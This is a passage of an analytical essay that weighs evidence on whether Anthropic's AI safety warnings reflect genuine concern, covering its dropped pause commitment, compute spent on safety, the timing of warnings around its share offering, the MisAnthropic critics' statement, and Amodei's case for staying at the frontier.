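Anthropic's founders can more easily answer the charge of personal greed because all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. thezvi reports that Anthropic has also contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

These are large sums, but they are weak evidence that the founders believe their warnings of catastrophe. A founder with shares worth $20 billion would still have $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge, and any rise in the share price would increase both what he keeps and what he gives away. Philanthropy changes what he wants the money for but doesn't remove his interest in a high valuation, and it might even make him more comfortable pursuing one. The pledge also depends mostly on the founders' word until they hand over the shares.

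According to thezvi, Anthropic's employees get votes on certain matters roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The public benefit fund has no vote.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's most important promise was its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the protections the policy required. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that Anthropic might therefore have had to stop while competitors continued.

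Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. Under the new version, it will consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

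Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that this was a change of direction. In an article that the AI Now Institute republished in part, Heidy Khlaaf said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

The reason is respectable, since a pause by one company may delay a dangerous capability by only a couple of months. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It could reply that it had hoped laws would bind them by now. By 2026 its models were also much more capable, so the promise was closer to requiring it to give something up. People with strong concern might abandon a promise they had come to think useless, so the invented example gives a broken pledge a probability of 0.3, not zero, even for them.

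Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. He defended a separate, weaker safety framework the same way. Calvin complained that this framework contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses its own models internally. Flexibility may well lead to better decisions, but outsiders then have to trust the company's judgement, and the original policy was valuable because it required less of that trust.

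After Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic still defended its record partly by citing the policy, which it said set out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic had dropped the policy's firmest commitment to stop seven months earlier, but few readers would have gathered that from its defence.

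Some evidence suggests that the new version affects decisions. In late October, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available, which would require the company to consider a delay. In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in the lead and how serious the risk is, so nobody else can establish when the condition applies.

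Anthropic's corporate structure is more binding, at least on ordinary shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against a public mission, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. But the founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal business, and thezvi reports that they can overrule the trust if employees support them. The founders could therefore make an expensive decision for safety even if other investors objected, which also makes it harder for them to blame shareholders if they don't.

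### Computing power for safety

A company that fears its models should spend on making them safer. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far cleverer than people, and promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. People familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received anything close to this and that managers repeatedly refused its requests. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, he said it had struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

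This is strong evidence against OpenAI because the promise was specific and the company's own researchers wanted the resources. Reputation can explain why OpenAI made the promise, since the 2023 announcement brought favourable attention and probably some good recruits, while the resources would have been due later. Liability can't explain it, because no law required such a promise.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, it would have 800 units in 2026. Twenty units would be 20 per cent of its supply in 2023 but only 2.5 per cent in 2026.

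At Anthropic, about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research went to safety in one sampled week. That looks low for a company that presents safety as its reason for existing, but the week may be unrepresentative and the figure depends on what counts as safety. Some safety research, such as reading a model's outputs or designing a test, mainly takes people's time, while a single experiment in training a new model may need thousands of chips. A company could therefore have a third of its researchers working on safety and still report 6 per cent. The figure would be more informative if Anthropic also published how many of its safety researchers' requests for computing power it had refused, since information about refusals is what made OpenAI's case so clear.

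Much of the remaining research is meant to make AI better at AI research. OpenAI has said it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mint reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and that the company's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Anthropic also told investors it would not be safe to let AI design its successors without supervision. Anthropic's position is therefore that it can automate the work and keep people in charge of it. A strongly concerned company might believe this, but so would nearly any company that wanted the commercial advantage, so the plan is at best weak evidence of concern. Spending 6 per cent on safety while carrying out this plan makes the second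 hypothesis somewhat likelier.

### Timing

Experts told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour with their September warnings and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were expected to go public, and according to the report, they treated Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders. Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

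The timing of warnings is a poor test of motive for a company that raises money so often. Anthropic sold shares in September 2025 and in February, May and November 2026, so any warning it gave during that period would have come within about three months of a sale and looked suspicious.

The evidence from the weeks just before the offering is more informative, but it is mixed. On 2 September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic could publish its prospectus as soon as the following week. Anthropic was telling customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. OpenAI, which was further from a listing, sounded more cautious and warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work by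 mistake.

The company nearer to its share offering sounded more obliging, at least to customers. It would probably have sounded more alarmed if executives thought that warnings helped sell shares. It's impossible to tell from the 85 per cent figure alone whether Anthropic had become less careful. If nearly all the earlier interruptions were mistakes, better filters could remove 85 per cent of them and still catch every dangerous request. Amodei said that his staff had spent months trying to reduce such mistakes.

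Ten days after the Axios report, Amodei published his essay asking the industry to slow down, and ten days after that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Calvin's supporters could reasonably see this as hypocrisy. But the company would have finished most of the work on the model before the essay appeared, and Amodei had asked everyone to slow down, not Anthropic alone. thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but won't slow down unless its competitors do. If a company with strong concern about safety would release the model with probability 0.7 and one with weak concern with probability 0.95, a reader who thought it 50 per cent likely that Anthropic's concern was strong should lower that to 42 per cent after the release. The release would count much more against Anthropic if it had promised to wait.

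Amodei has kept warning about AI since the offering. He spoke about safety on the first day of trading and published his most detailed proposal for government controls eleven days later. If his only reason for warning had been to sell the shares, he could have stopped once the company had the $81.3 billion, although executives still benefit from a high share price after a listing.

### The MisAnthropic statement

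The day before the shares began trading, about 90 people signed a public statement accusing Anthropic of failing several of these tests. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. In 2023 it had persuaded both Altman and Amodei to sign a one-sentence warning about extinction (Dellinger, 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*).

*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". Its signatories accuse the company of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The preamble acknowledges that competitors are in the same race, but says only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead.

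The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Nate Soares and Max Tegmark, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. All three could sign because the text makes the motive claim and part of the effect claim without committing anyone to a view on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

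*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three more specific charges from the organisers. The first is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while offering it to investors as an advantage. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reports Tegmark's added claim that the company does this "in private". If he means the pitch to investors, he is mistaken, because Anthropic made it in a prospectus that anyone could read. The warning and the pitch are consistent if Anthropic thinks the technology is both valuable and dangerous, and the real complaint is that it keeps developing the technology anyway.

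The second charge, that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, is accurate. The third is about lobbying, where its record is more mixed. Anthropic says publicly that federal law should override state AI laws only narrowly, but the draft bill it circulated privately in Congress went further. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said after the leak that Anthropic would revise the language to better match its published position, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

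Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, but has left, and xAI's owner now rents a data centre to Anthropic. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which benefits when people use open models. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI for a token salary. But these interests can't explain most of the signatures, and the signatories include several mathematicians and philosophers with nothing obvious to gain.

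Hendrycks also said that "numerous" AI safety groups agreed with the statement in private but were afraid to lose funding or relationships by signing. If so, signing was risky for people in that field, which makes their signatures stronger evidence of conviction, and the list understates their discontent. He named none of the groups, so nobody can check this. At least one critic, the open-model supporter Nathan Lambert, did not sign because he found the wording too strong, although he believes that Anthropic seeks power.

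Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. A spokesperson later answered Anthropic's critics in general terms, saying in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the company wants "to create a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Amodei makes this argument more fully in his reply to Calvin. He says that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. If a careful company is among the leaders, he argues, it can show that safeguards are compatible with commercial success, which will pressure competitors to copy them. In his experience, that pressure is "hugely more effective" when the careful company is at the frontier. Anthropic was blunter in a comment on the White House accord. Its statement that "you can't do safety from second place" is on Calvin's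 list of complaints.

Competitors have copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities within a year of Anthropic's policy. In September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. A company that nobody regarded as a serious competitor would probably have had less influence.

Competition can also weaken safety commitments. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's safety efforts now depend partly on those of its competitors, and its delays depend partly on its position in the race. If several companies have policies like these, one careless competitor can give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

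Coxon wrote that his former colleagues at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no competitor would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). Every competitor can reason the same way. Altman told Musk in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first, which led to OpenAI. Six years later, several OpenAI employees decided that the company wasn't careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Each group may have been right to distrust the existing company, but each also added a competitor.

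In Albergotti's article, the commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but thinks that by building AI they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem but said it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic could be more careful than its competitors and still be the most dangerous if it is also the fastest.

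A lead helps safety only if the company is sometimes willing to give up part of it. Amodei says Anthropic did this with Mythos, giving up months of its lead so that defenders had time to repair their software. This is what one would expect if his argument is right, and a company that wanted the lead only for profit would have been less likely to do it.

But the argument can also justify almost anything except falling behind. Calvin's list includes about $500 billion in deals for computing power and a team to design Anthropic's own chips, and Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. A company that only wanted to win would do the same things. Outsiders could more easily tell whether that was Anthropic's only aim if it stated in advance, as it did in 2023, what would make it stop even if it lost its lead.
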